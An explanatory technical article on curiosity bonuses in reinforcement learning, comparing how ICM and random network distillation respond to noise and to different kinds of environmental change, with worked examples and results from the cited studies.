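# Why ICM and RND keep exploring when the environment changes, and whether they should

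## Curiosity rewards and the ways an environment can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, usually the current screen), takes an action, and receives the next observation and a numerical reward. An observation, the action taken, and the next observation together make up a transition. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. A discount factor of 0.99, for example, reduces a reward's value by one per cent for each step of delay.

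The reward that comes with the task is the extrinsic reward, and it is often rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a maze built on the game Doom in which the agent earned 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room, even a perfect player needed about 350 steps to get there. An agent that wanders at random almost never arrives, so it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, or bonus, which the agent computes for itself to encourage exploration. The agent then trains on the combined reward

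$$r = r_{ext} + \beta \, r_{int}$$

where β sets how much the bonus counts. If β is too small the bonus has no effect, and if it is too large the agent explores and never gets round to the task. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow the weight to shrink as training goes on. That is sensible in a world that stays the same. In a world that changes it carries a risk, because a weight that has already shrunk to zero leaves the agent with no bonus when the change comes.

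Pathak and colleagues introduced the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which gives the agent a bonus for errors in predicting learned features of the next observation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent a bonus for a trained network's errors in imitating a fixed, random network. Both bonuses fade as the networks learn, but they can return when the environment changes and the predictions fail again, which may be good or bad depending on what changed.

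### Paying for prediction errors

Rewarding an agent for prediction errors is an older idea than ICM or RND. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described an agent with a "world model", a network that predicts the next input from past inputs and actions, and a reward for the model's errors. Such an agent seeks out situations that its model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its errors and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom. The same paper noted that in a partly random environment, the model keeps making errors and the agent keeps collecting reward even when there is nothing left to learn. Schmidhuber therefore proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of the errors themselves. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly deterministic, the resulting agent's model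 improved up to ten times faster than one trained by random search. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, later presented both rules, dating the reward for errors to 1990 and the reward for improvements to 1991.

Rewarding improvement can still fail when observations are noisy. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares this rule with rewarding raw prediction error in a world with noisy cells. The raw-error rule failed completely. A simple one-step version of the improvement rule did much better, but its final mean model error was still higher than that of an agent that acted at random (2.939 against 2.348), because single noisy samples produced spurious "improvements".

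### Errors that more data removes, and errors that it does not

Prediction error can have quite different causes, and the bonus is a single number that lumps them together.

Learnable, or epistemic, uncertainty is error that more data would remove. An agent's model will wrongly predict what an unfamiliar lever does, but after enough pulls it will predict the result correctly.

Irreducible noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is error that no amount of data would remove. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of betting on a hidden roll of a die. A player who understands the game still cannot predict whether a bet on six will win, and more bets would not help. The paper also shows that if the bonus for prediction error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, then with unlimited experience its average falls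 to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random the outcome is, and stops there. For a bet that loses five times in six, the entropy is about 0.65 bits, so an agent with a perfect model of the game would keep receiving that much per bet, on average, forever.

A source of endless unpredictable observations attracts an agent rewarded for prediction error. The standard name for this trap is the noisy TV. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues describe it as a thought experiment with a television showing white noise, and note that a coin flip would have the same effect.

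A simple calculation shows why the attraction is so strong. Suppose a screen shows a fresh coin toss at every step, coded 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the model trains. If that error is the bonus and the discount factor is 0.99, the bonuses add up to 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25. A new corridor that gives a bonus of 1 per step for ten steps, and then nothing, adds up to less than 10. If the bonus is the only reward, staying in front of the screen is the better policy, and an agent that learns to do so has been trained correctly.

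Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* by putting a TV in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning to reach the goal, although some agents eventually reached it consistently. So the TV can delay an agent without trapping it permanently, at least when there is also an extrinsic reward to find.

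*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noisy TV. In the first, the TV is already on, so noise reaches the agent whatever it does. In the second, the agent holds the remote control, and noise appears only when it presses a button. This agent-triggered noise is harder for ICM because the agent's own actions cause it.

The split between learnable and irreducible error is less clear in a trained network than in theory. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues list two further reasons for a high error. The model may be too limited or lack information it needs, and the training procedure may fail to find the best model available. More data of the same sort does not help with either problem, so the bonus behaves as it does with noise, even though neither problem is noise in the environment. A regular process that is too complicated for the model can therefore keep an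 agent watching, just as a noisy TV does.

### Five kinds of change

An environment's statistics are the probability distributions of the agent's observations, the outcomes of its actions, and the noise in both. Any of these can change, and so can the reward rule. The table illustrates each kind of change with the same imaginary maze.

| What changes | In the maze | Can the agent learn it? |
|---|---|---|
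| Observations look new | Someone repaints the walls | Yes |
| Actions have new consequences | A lever that opened a door now shuts it | Yes |
| The reward rule is new | The prize moves from the red ball to the green one | Yes, but only from the rewards |
| More noise, independent of the agent | Static covers part of the camera picture | Not the static itself |
| More agent-triggered noise | A new button shows a random picture at each press | Not the pictures themselves |

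Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) tested changes of the first three sorts in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. They swapped the colours of the items and the background in a simple grid world, altered the length of the pole in a pole-balancing task, and inverted the reward rule so that items worth +1 became worth −1. Real changes often combine several sorts. For example, when they rotated the agent's view by 90 degrees, this changed both how the picture looked and which way it shifted when the agent moved.

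A new reward rule differs from the other changes because it can leave the agent's observations the same. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that touches objects for reward. If a new object appears, the robot can see it. But if the old object starts to bring punishment instead of +10, the robot's camera shows exactly what it showed before. A bonus that depends only on predicting observations won't respond to the new rule until the agent's behaviour shifts and takes it somewhere unfamiliar. For this reason, Steinparz and colleagues added a separate network that predicts the extrinsic reward, and rewarded the agent for that network's errors too.

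No agent can predict the next frame of static, but an agent can learn where the static appears, how strong it is and which button triggers it, because these are regular. A method that estimates how much noise to expect relies on this regularity. A bonus equal to the raw prediction error doesn't account for it, so it keeps rewarding the agent even after the agent has seen enough to know that the button only produces noise.

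A change can also be learnable without being worth learning. Pathak and colleagues instead sort the sources of change in an agent's observations into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as leaves moving in a breeze). They want a bonus to depend only on the first two. A shadow that crosses the floor on a fixed schedule is perfectly learnable but may be of no use to the agent. The other driver's car will never be fully predictable, but an agent that ignores it is likely to crash.

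### Once, repeatedly or gradually

The timing of a change matters about as much as its kind. After a single abrupt change, learnable error jumps, then shrinks as the model adapts. If the environment keeps changing, the outcome depends on whether the model has time to adapt between changes. Steinparz and colleagues switched the colours every 500,000 steps, which they judged long enough for the agent to master an unchanging version of the task. They also inverted the reward rule every million or every 100,000 steps, either gradually over the interval or abruptly at its end. The agents had the most difficulty with abrupt changes every 100,000 steps.

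Gradual change need not cause a jump in prediction error. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models such change with a quantity, hidden from the agent, that drifts like a noisy sine wave and alters what actions do. Earlier conditions return from time to time. A model that adapts as the quantity drifts may have only slightly higher error throughout, and one that retains what it learned under earlier conditions may have little error when they return.

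Learnable change becomes something like noise if it repeats often enough. If the lever in the maze swaps its function once a year, the agent can learn each new arrangement and profit from it, but if the lever swaps at random on every pull, the agent can only guess what it will do. Whether the change is learnable depends on how long an arrangement lasts compared with how long the agent takes to learn it.

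Part of an environment can also change without affecting what the agent experiences under its current policy, and *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) studies such changes. For example, if a lock changes in a corridor that the agent no longer visits, its predictions stay as accurate as before, so no bonus can rise in response until the agent goes there for some other reason.

Results for one kind of change therefore do not necessarily hold for another. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) classifies each test by which component changes, when it changes, and what evidence the agent receives about the change. It argues that tests with an announced switch of reward and tests with a hidden, recurring change in dynamics do not provide interchangeable evidence that a method can adapt.

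### Four things that "robust" can mean

Papers on curiosity often call a method robust, but they do not all mean the same thing. At least four properties are called robustness or could easily be mistaken for it.

The bonus may rise again after a change. Steinparz and colleagues rely on this, so for them a strong reaction is a success. In their experiments, the observation model's error jumped when the observations changed, and they used that error to send the agent back to the parts of the world that had changed.

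The bonus may stay high because noise has risen. On a graph, this can look identical to the previous case, at least for a while, since both begin with a jump in error. The agent is still exploring in the sense that it still receives a bonus, but it may be doing nothing except pressing the remote control. If the error later falls, that suggests the agent is learning something. If it stays high, the cause is unclear, since repeated learnable changes would also keep it high. A measure separate from the bonus, such as the number of distinct places the agent visits, is needed to tell whether the agent is still exploring its environment or is stuck on the noise.

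The bonus may be unaffected by a change that does not matter, which is the desired result. Pathak and colleagues call ICM robust in this sense. When they replaced 40% of the agent's picture with white noise, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score in the maze, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

Finally, a policy that has stopped learning (a frozen policy) may still work in a new place. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward, then ran it unchanged on other levels. It covered a distance of 319.3 on Level 3 but only 31.9 on Level 2, which is set at night and looks quite different. The curiosity bonus has no effect during such a run, so the result reflects what the agent had already learned, not how its curiosity responds to novelty.

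Evidence for one of these properties is little or no evidence for the others. The Mario experiment shows this within a single game. When Pathak and colleagues switched learning back on, with curiosity still the only reward, the ranking of the two levels reversed. On Level 2, where the frozen policy had failed, the agent recovered and reached 466. On Level 3, where the frozen policy had done well, the agent got stuck, the bonus fell almost to zero, and the policy decayed until it covered only 97.5.

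The noise experiments give reason for the same caution. In Pathak and colleagues' maze, ICM's features let it ignore a patch of on-screen static that the agent did not control. Features of the same kind did not protect the agent from noise in Burda and colleagues' maze, where it could set off the noise itself by changing the channel on a TV.

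## How ICM decides which changes are surprising

ICM succeeds with the static and fails with the television because of how it builds its features. It converts each observation into a list of numbers, the features, and predicts the next features rather than the next picture. It gives a bonus only for errors in that prediction, so a change in the environment can affect the bonus only if it affects the features.

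### Three networks, two losses and a bonus

Pathak and colleagues built ICM from three networks, which learn from the transitions that the agent collects while its policy is training.

The encoder $\phi$ turns an observation $s_t$ into features $\phi(s_t)$. In the Doom maze, each input was four consecutive greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels, 7,056 values in total, which the encoder reduced to 288 features.

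The inverse model takes the features of two successive observations, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and predicts which action $a_t$ the agent took between them. The Doom agent had four actions (move forward, move left, move right, do nothing), so the inverse model gave a probability to each. Its loss, $L_I$, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent took.

The forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$. Its loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the real features:

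$$L_F = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The bonus is this same error multiplied by a constant η:

$$r_{int} = \tfrac{\eta}{2} \, \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

If there were only two features, and the forward model predicted (1, 3) when the real values were (1, 5), the squared distance would be 4 and the bonus would be 2η. The inverse model's errors affect the bonus only indirectly, by shaping the features.

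Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, $(1 - w) L_I + w L_F$. Pathak and colleagues set w to 0.2, so the inverse loss had four times the weight of the forward loss. The policy learns to seek transitions with a large forward error, which gives the forward model more training data on those transitions.

The forward loss alone could not train the encoder, because the easiest way to make features predictable is to give every observation the same ones. The forward error, and therefore the bonus, would then be zero everywhere. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) explains why adding an inverse loss prevents this collapse. If all observations have the same features, the inverse model can only make the same prediction every time. To predict the action better, it needs features that carry information about it.

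### Why the features leave things out

When the agent in the maze moves left, the walls in its view shift to the right. Encoding the position of the walls therefore helps the inverse model identify the action. Leaves blowing outside a window look much the same whatever the agent does, so encoding them does not help. Pathak and colleagues concluded that the features would leave out things like the leaves, and that the agent would get no bonus for failing to predict them.

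This argument shows only that the inverse model does not need the leaves, not that training removes them. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* that an encoder could pass on the whole observation unchanged, leaves included, and still give the inverse model everything it needs. They therefore add a bottleneck, a limit on how much information the features can carry.

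Two weaker pressures also help keep details like the movement of leaves out of ICM's features. One is the small number of features. The other is the forward loss, since the joint objective in the 2017 paper implies that this loss trains the encoder as well as the forward model. Encoding the leaves' unpredictable movement would raise the forward loss without lowering the inverse loss, so training would tend to remove this information. A version of ICM that trains its encoder only on the inverse loss lacks this second pressure.

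Ivashkov and colleagues tested the same pair of losses in a model built for planning rather than exploration. In one test, the actions moved one dot on a white canvas while a second dot moved at random. Nearly all the variation in the encoder's 64 features lay along two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. In another test, the features captured a triangle's orientation only when the actions could turn it. A decoder trained to redraw the picture from the features produced a sharp triangle in that case, but a blob averaged over all orientations when the triangle turned at random.

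In the dot test, the second dot's movements did not help predict the actions because the actions were random. A trained agent, however, chooses actions based on what it sees. If it has learned to stop whenever a light flashes, the flash helps the inverse model predict "stop", and the encoder may keep information about the light even though the agent cannot control it. Ivashkov and colleagues list distractors of this sort as a limitation. To prove a guarantee for their own method, Lamb and colleagues assume that irrelevant noise does not influence the agent's actions. Nothing ensures this in ICM, because its policy sees the whole picture.

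### The 2017 test with white noise

In Pathak and colleagues' test of the filter, the white noise covered a fixed 40% of the agent's picture. The agent always started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, and each episode ended when it found the vest or after 2,100 steps. The version that predicted raw pixels had no inverse model.

The two versions learned this task at about the same speed without the noise, so the noise probably explains why the pixel version did so much worse when it was added. ICM has a perfect score in the paper's text, but according to the graph's caption, it succeeded "most of the times".

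Pathak and colleagues also tested agents whose curiosity bonus was replaced with random numbers drawn from several distributions. None of these agents reached the goal, so a fluctuating reward alone does not explain ICM's success in the maze.

The noise test covers a narrow case, though. The static was present throughout, always in the same part of the picture, and the agent's actions had no effect on it, so the encoder could learn to leave it out from the beginning. Pathak and colleagues did not test static that appears later, after the features have settled and the bonus has faded.

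### The 2018 test with a television

A year later, Burda, Pathak and colleagues used a different maze, with nine rooms and a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel.

The television drastically slowed learning with both encoders tested. One encoder learned inverse-dynamics features, as in ICM. The other produced random features using fixed random weights, and a forward model learned to predict its outputs. This second setup differs from RND, which has no forward model.

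A random encoder isn't trained to filter anything out, so it is no surprise that the television distracted the agent that used random features. The inverse-dynamics features failed because the inverse loss trains the encoder to record which channel is on, which the forward model cannot predict. To tell "change the channel" apart from "turn left" or "do nothing", the inverse model needs information about whether the picture on the television has changed. Because the encoder processes each observation separately, a change of channel shows up in the features only if different channels have different features.

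Suppose the television has ten channels, and each has its own feature, which is 1 when that channel is on and 0 otherwise. If every press selects one of the ten at random, the forward model's best prediction is 0.1 for each feature. The squared distance is then 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, so the agent gets a reward of 0.45η for every press, however long the model trains.

An encoder could avoid some of these traps. If a button fills the screen with static for one step, a single feature for "static on" or "static off" is enough to identify the action. The forward model can predict that feature perfectly because it takes the action as input. But the inverse loss does not force the encoder to keep only that feature, and in practice agents still get trapped. When Hou and colleagues gave agents in a simple driving task an action that replaced the observation with random numbers, the state coverage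 of an agent using inverse-dynamics curiosity fell from 90.92% to 12.80%.

The 2017 and 2018 tests alone do not prove that their results differed because of the agent's control over the noise. They used different mazes and learning algorithms, and the 2018 maze had no version in which the television changed by itself. Later work supports the explanation. Jarrett and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter out noise that is independent of the agent but may fail when the agent's actions cause the noise.

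*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a trap of this kind in an ordinary Atari game, *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which reappear in random places each time the car leaves one maze and enters another. The car can also drop dynamite, which explodes at a moment that is hard to predict. An agent trained only on ICM's bonus kept leaving and re-entering mazes while dropping dynamite. Its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered far less of the maze, so the score was a misleading measure of how well it explored.

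### What the bonus should do after each kind of change

Suppose something changes in the imaginary maze with the lever, the coloured balls and the painted walls after ICM has trained there for a long time. Before the change, its forward model predicted well and the bonus was close to zero.

ICM is best suited to a case where a lever that used to open a door now shuts it. The door moves when the agent pulls the lever, and this movement helps the inverse model identify the action, so the features are likely to include the door. The forward model predicts an open door, but the real features show a closed one, so the agent gets a bonus for pulling the lever. The bonus should fade as the forward model learns the new rule, at a speed that depends on how fast the networks train.

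When walls are repainted, how much the bonus rises depends on the encoder's past training as well as on the change itself. Wall colour doesn't affect what the agent's actions do, so an ideal encoder would leave it out and the bonus would not change. A real encoder trained only on grey walls may produce odd features for red ones. The forward model's predictions then fail, and the agent gets a larger bonus until the networks adjust. The rise should be smaller if the encoder has already trained on walls of many colours.

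ICM's formulas don't include the extrinsic reward, so moving the prize from the red ball to the green one should not change the bonus until the agent's behaviour changes.

If static starts to cover part of the picture, the bonus will probably rise temporarily, because the encoder has not yet learned to filter the static out. The bonus should then fall, but it may not fall all the way if the static hides something important. For example, if the agent can no longer see whether a door is open, it cannot predict whether walking forward will take it through, and that error remains however well the encoder filters out the static.

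A new button that shows a random picture at each press should raise the bonus and keep it high. For the first few presses, though, the bonus looks the same as it does for the changed lever.

### When the filter hides a change that matters

The inverse task only weakly encourages the encoder to represent things that affect the agent but that the agent cannot control, such as the other driver's car. For example, suppose a gate in the maze opens and shuts on a timer. The gate helps to predict the agent's action only when the agent is next to it, because it then affects whether "forward" moves the view. The encoder's features may therefore leave the gate out. If they do, the forward model makes no error about the gate when the timer changes, and the agent gets no bonus for investigating. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues mention the risk that inverse-dynamics features may leave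 out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves that features can be as informative about actions as possible and still leave out something that determines the reward. In the paper's example, an agent that plans with such features gets half the best possible return (0.5 instead of 1.0). Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward as well does not fix the problem. ICM is less affected because its policy has its own layers and receives the full observation. The agent can still learn about the gate if it happens to go there and the gate matters for the extrinsic reward, but it loses the bonus that would have sent it there.

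The filter can even hide changes in where the agent's own actions take it. In a circular corridor of nine cells, an agent can step clockwise, step anticlockwise or stand still. If the encoder labels the cells A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, any move from A to B, B to C or C to A must be clockwise, so the inverse model is always right. The forward model is always right too, so the bonus is zero. If the corridor is then changed so that a clockwise step from the second cell leads to the sixth cell instead of the third, the bonus stays at zero, because both cells are labelled C.

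Real encoders make similar mistakes. Lamb and colleagues trained one on pictures of a robot arm that moved between nine positions. When trained with a one-step inverse model like ICM's, the encoder gave three positions (centre-left, centre and centre-right) the same features. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) shows that this can happen even in a world with no randomness.

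The encoder can also discard useful information when one part of the observation reveals the action. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) gives the example of a small display in the corner of the screen that shows the agent's last action. The inverse model can infer the action from the display alone, so the encoder may drop the rest of the picture, including the agent's own position. In ICM, the forward model would then have only the display to predict, which is easy, and the bonus would fade long before the agent had explored the environment.

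Later methods address some of these faults. Lamb and colleagues train the inverse model to predict the first action taken between two observations several steps apart. In the corridor, this separates cells that share a label, because the best first step depends on the destination. With the bottleneck added, their encoder distinguished all nine positions of the arm. They prove that the method finds everything relevant to control and nothing else under certain conditions, including that the number of relevant states is finite and that actions have fixed consequences. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) showed that this method can also fail and added a loss for predicting the next features. This brings the method closer to ICM, which combines an inverse and a forward loss.

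Two papers sort the uncontrollable parts of the world rather than simply discarding them. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) counts uncontrollable things as relevant if they affect what the agent can do, which would include the gate. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse loss to divide the features into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than with the standard inverse loss. Both methods learn features, and better features do not by themselves stop a forward model from failing to predict a random television channel.

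### When the features move and the world does not

ICM's bonus can also rise when nothing in the environment has changed, because the encoder keeps learning and may give a familiar room different features after an update. Suppose a room has a feature with the value 1.0, which the forward model predicts exactly. If an update to the encoder changes the value to 1.2 and the forward model still predicts 1.0, the agent gets a bonus of 0.02η for entering the room. The bonus disappears once the forward model learns to predict 1.2, unless the encoder has changed the value again by then.

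The scale of the features can also drift. If every feature doubles, the inverse model can compensate by halving its weights, and its loss stays the same. But a forward error of the same relative size also doubles, so its square and the bonus quadruple. Burda and colleagues limited this problem in their maze experiments by normalizing the features to a consistent scale. They also divided the rewards by a running estimate of the rewards' spread.

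A real change can cause this effect in places it did not touch. If someone repaints one wing of the maze, the encoder adjusts to the new colours. Because the same network encodes every room, the features of the other wing may shift too, and the agent may then get a bonus in rooms that have not changed. A higher bonus in a room therefore does not prove that the room has changed.

Freezing the encoder would stop the drift, but the encoder would first need suitable training. Burda and colleagues note that an agent acting at random mostly sees the area around its starting point, so an encoder trained on those images would not generalize to the rest of the environment. Random features avoid this problem because they need no training and stay fixed. Agents with inverse-dynamics features earned more game reward than agents with random features in only 55% of 48 Atari games. In games with little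 noise, then, learning what to filter out gave only a small advantage over a fixed, untrained encoder. The learned features did transfer better to a *Super Mario Bros.* level with a different colour scheme, though Burda and colleagues considered this early evidence that needed testing in more environments.

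## How RND recognises unfamiliar observations

RND has no encoder to train, so it avoids the drift in ICM's features, but it also lacks ICM's filter. It measures how well a trained network matches the output of a fixed network. Both networks receive only the new observation, not the action or the previous observation.

### Two networks and one observation

The target network $f$ turns an observation into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and stay fixed, so the list has no particular meaning, but the same observation always produces the same list. The predictor network $\hat{f}$ receives the same observation and trains to produce the same list. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists:

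$$r_{int} = \lVert \hat{f}(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

If the target's output is (2, −1) and the untrained predictor's is (0, 0), the bonus is 4 + 1 = 5. If training moves the predictor's output to (1.9, −1), the bonus for the same observation is 0.01.

In the RND paper's Atari experiments, Burda and colleagues usually ran 128 copies of a game at once. After every 128 steps in each copy, they computed the bonuses, trained the policy on the whole batch and trained the predictor on about a quarter of it. The predictor's loss is the same squared distance as the bonus, so training on an observation directly reduces its bonus. They also rescaled the observations and the bonuses, which affects how the bonus behaves after a change.

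The policy received four consecutive frames, but the target and predictor received only one, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Anything a single frame does not show, such as which way an object is moving, cannot affect the bonus.

RND's main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and rewards that can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained on the RND bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms. In one episode, the bonus was largest when the agent first picked up a torch, and it had smaller peaks at rare events such as narrowly escaping an enemy.

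### Why familiar observations earn little

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested whether RND's error behaves this way, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, changing the proportions but not the total number of images. The error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

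The formula does not guarantee this. The predictor could become an exact copy of the target, and the bonus would then be zero even for observations the agent had never met. Burda and colleagues take the digit experiment as evidence that ordinary training does not generalize that far. The predictor may still generalize too far for the bonus to be useful in a long training run. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) states that RND's bonus disappears over time as the predictor adapts, and lists this as a serious drawback.

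Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, work out how the error spreads from one observation to another in networks of unlimited width. In such networks, training on one observation changes the error on another in proportion to a fixed measure of their similarity, the neural tangent kernel. Suppose the predictor has one output and trains on a single observation $x_1$ until its error there is zero. The remaining error on a new observation $x$ is then

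$$e(x) = e_0(x) - c \, e_0(x_1)$$

where $e_0$ is the error before training and $c$ is the kernel's value for the pair, divided by its value for $x_1$ with itself. If both errors started at 2, the bonus for $x$ was 4 before training. With $c = 0.9$ the error falls to 0.2 and the bonus to 0.04. With $c = 0.1$ the error is still 1.8 and the bonus 3.24.

Zanger and colleagues also prove that in this limit the average bonus is proportional to the variance among the predictions of many networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. That variance depends on the inputs the networks trained on but not on the outputs they were trained to produce. RND's bonus therefore depends on which observations the predictor has trained on, not on what followed them. In tests with small networks, the two quantities matched more closely as the networks grew wider. How closely they agree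 in networks of ordinary width, which also learn features during training, is still an open question.

Observations that are similar to a network may not look similar to a person. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, use a closely related signal: what remains when a trained network tries to cancel the output of a fixed random one. In a simple curve-fitting test, they found that with an ordinary random network, the uncertainty collapsed in the gaps between clusters of training data, where it should have stayed high. It did stay high with a random network built from cosine waves. If RND generalizes in the same way, an observation between two familiar groups could receive only a small bonus even though the agent has never seen anything like it.

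### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues designed RND to avoid prediction error from randomness and from an inadequate model, two of the four sources introduced earlier. The table compares ICM's forward model with RND on these two sources.

| Source of error | ICM's forward model | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too little similar training data | Unfamiliar transitions | Unfamiliar observations |
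| Randomness in the correct answer | Outcomes that vary by chance | None, because the target is fixed |
| Missing information, or a model too limited for the task | Possible, for example when a door is out of view | None, if the predictor can represent the target |
| Training that fails to find the best model | Possible | Possible |

In RND, randomness does not cause prediction error, because the target network's output is a deterministic function of the observation. Missing information does not cause it either, because the predictor receives the same input as the target. If the two networks also have the same architecture, the predictor is capable of matching the target exactly.

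RND's predictor receives an observation and predicts the target's output for that same observation, so RND gives no bonus for a random transition between two familiar observations. Burda and colleagues tested this by changing only the prediction task, so that the predictor had to use the current observation and the action to predict the target's output for the next observation. This is the forward model with random features from the television maze.

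The Atari games had "sticky actions": at each step, the game repeated the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the forward model ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so its prediction error never went away. It scored 400 on average, against 2,497 for an agent with no bonus and 8,152 for RND. Both rooms were familiar, so RND did not reward crossing between them.

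### Thirty pictures or endless static

Suppose a television in the maze shows one of 30 fixed pictures, chosen at random each time the agent presses the remote control. The next picture is unpredictable, so ICM can keep rewarding every press, as with the ten-channel television earlier. RND's predictor only has to learn the target's output for each picture, not predict which picture comes next. Once it has learned all 30 outputs, the bonus is close to zero.

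A television that shows thirty pictures may produce many more than thirty observations, because it looks different from every spot in the room. With four such televisions in view, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, combinations of pictures even if the agent stays still. The predictor can learn these quickly if what it learns about each screen carries over to new combinations. Otherwise, a finite set of pictures could keep the bonus high for a very long time.

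Suppose the screen shows new random pixels in every frame. The target's output for each image is still fixed, so in theory more data would remove the error. But the same image almost never appears twice, so the predictor has almost never been trained on the next one. Whether the bonus fades depends on how well the predictor generalizes from old static to new static.

Suppose a target has one output, which is either 5.3 or 4.7 for every image of static, depending on the exact pixels. A predictor that starts by outputting 0 has a squared error of about 25. It can soon learn to output 5 for anything that looks like static, which cuts the error to 0.09. To remove the rest, it must learn how the target responds to individual pixels, and that may take far more training.

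Even this small remaining bonus can keep an agent watching the static. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.09 at every step adds up to 9. The new corridor from the earlier example, worth 1 per step for ten steps, adds up to about 9.6, so it is more attractive while it is new. Once the corridor's bonus has faded, the static is the best remaining source of reward.

Jarrett and colleagues classify RND as robust to noise in principle, because its target is deterministic, but they make the same qualification that if the noise is diffuse enough, the predictor may never learn the target well and the agent may still get stuck. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) compared televisions showing up to 30 animal pictures with televisions showing random pixels, but it tested only ICM and its own method, so it does not settle how RND would behave.

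If the predictor generalizes widely, the bonus for static will soon fade, but a new room that resembles an old one may also earn little bonus. Narrower generalization will make the new room stand out, but static will keep earning a bonus too.

### What RND should do in the changed maze

Suppose RND has trained in the imaginary maze until its bonus is close to zero everywhere, and then something changes.

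If someone repaints the walls, the observations are unfamiliar, so the bonus should rise wherever the new paint is in view. The size of the rise depends on how differently the networks respond to the new walls. With greyscale frames like those in the Atari experiments, red paint as bright as the old grey would not change the bonus. RND has no filter like ICM's, so it rewards useless novelty as readily as useful novelty, and an unfamiliar car raises the bonus even though the agent cannot control it.

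The lever that used to open a door and now shuts it gives the opposite result. The agent has often stood by the lever with the door open, and often with it shut. Both observations are familiar, so RND should give no bonus for the new rule, while ICM should. RND would give a bonus if the change led somewhere new, for example if the lever now opened a trapdoor to a cellar the agent had never visited. But that bonus would come from the look of the cellar, and it would fade once the cellar was familiar, whether or not the agent had learned how the lever works.

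*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch et al., 2022) demonstrates this with a corridor of blue and white tiles. The agent moves forward one tile per step and observes only the colour of the tile beneath it. The colours alternate until the end of the corridor, where several blue tiles come in a row. RND's bonus had already vanished by then, and it stayed at zero through the surprising sequence because blue was familiar. A version of RND that took several consecutive frames as input could have reacted, since "blue, blue" would have been new.

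The method that Ramesh and colleagues propose predicts a discounted sum of random features over future observations, and it did produce a spike at the last tiles. If the discount factor is zero, only the current observation counts and the prediction task is the same as RND's. With a longer horizon, the target depends on what happens next, so chance affects it again. To deal with this, the method multiplies the prediction error by the disagreement among several predictors. RND's target leaves transitions out, which is why RND resists random transitions but also fails to detect changed ones.

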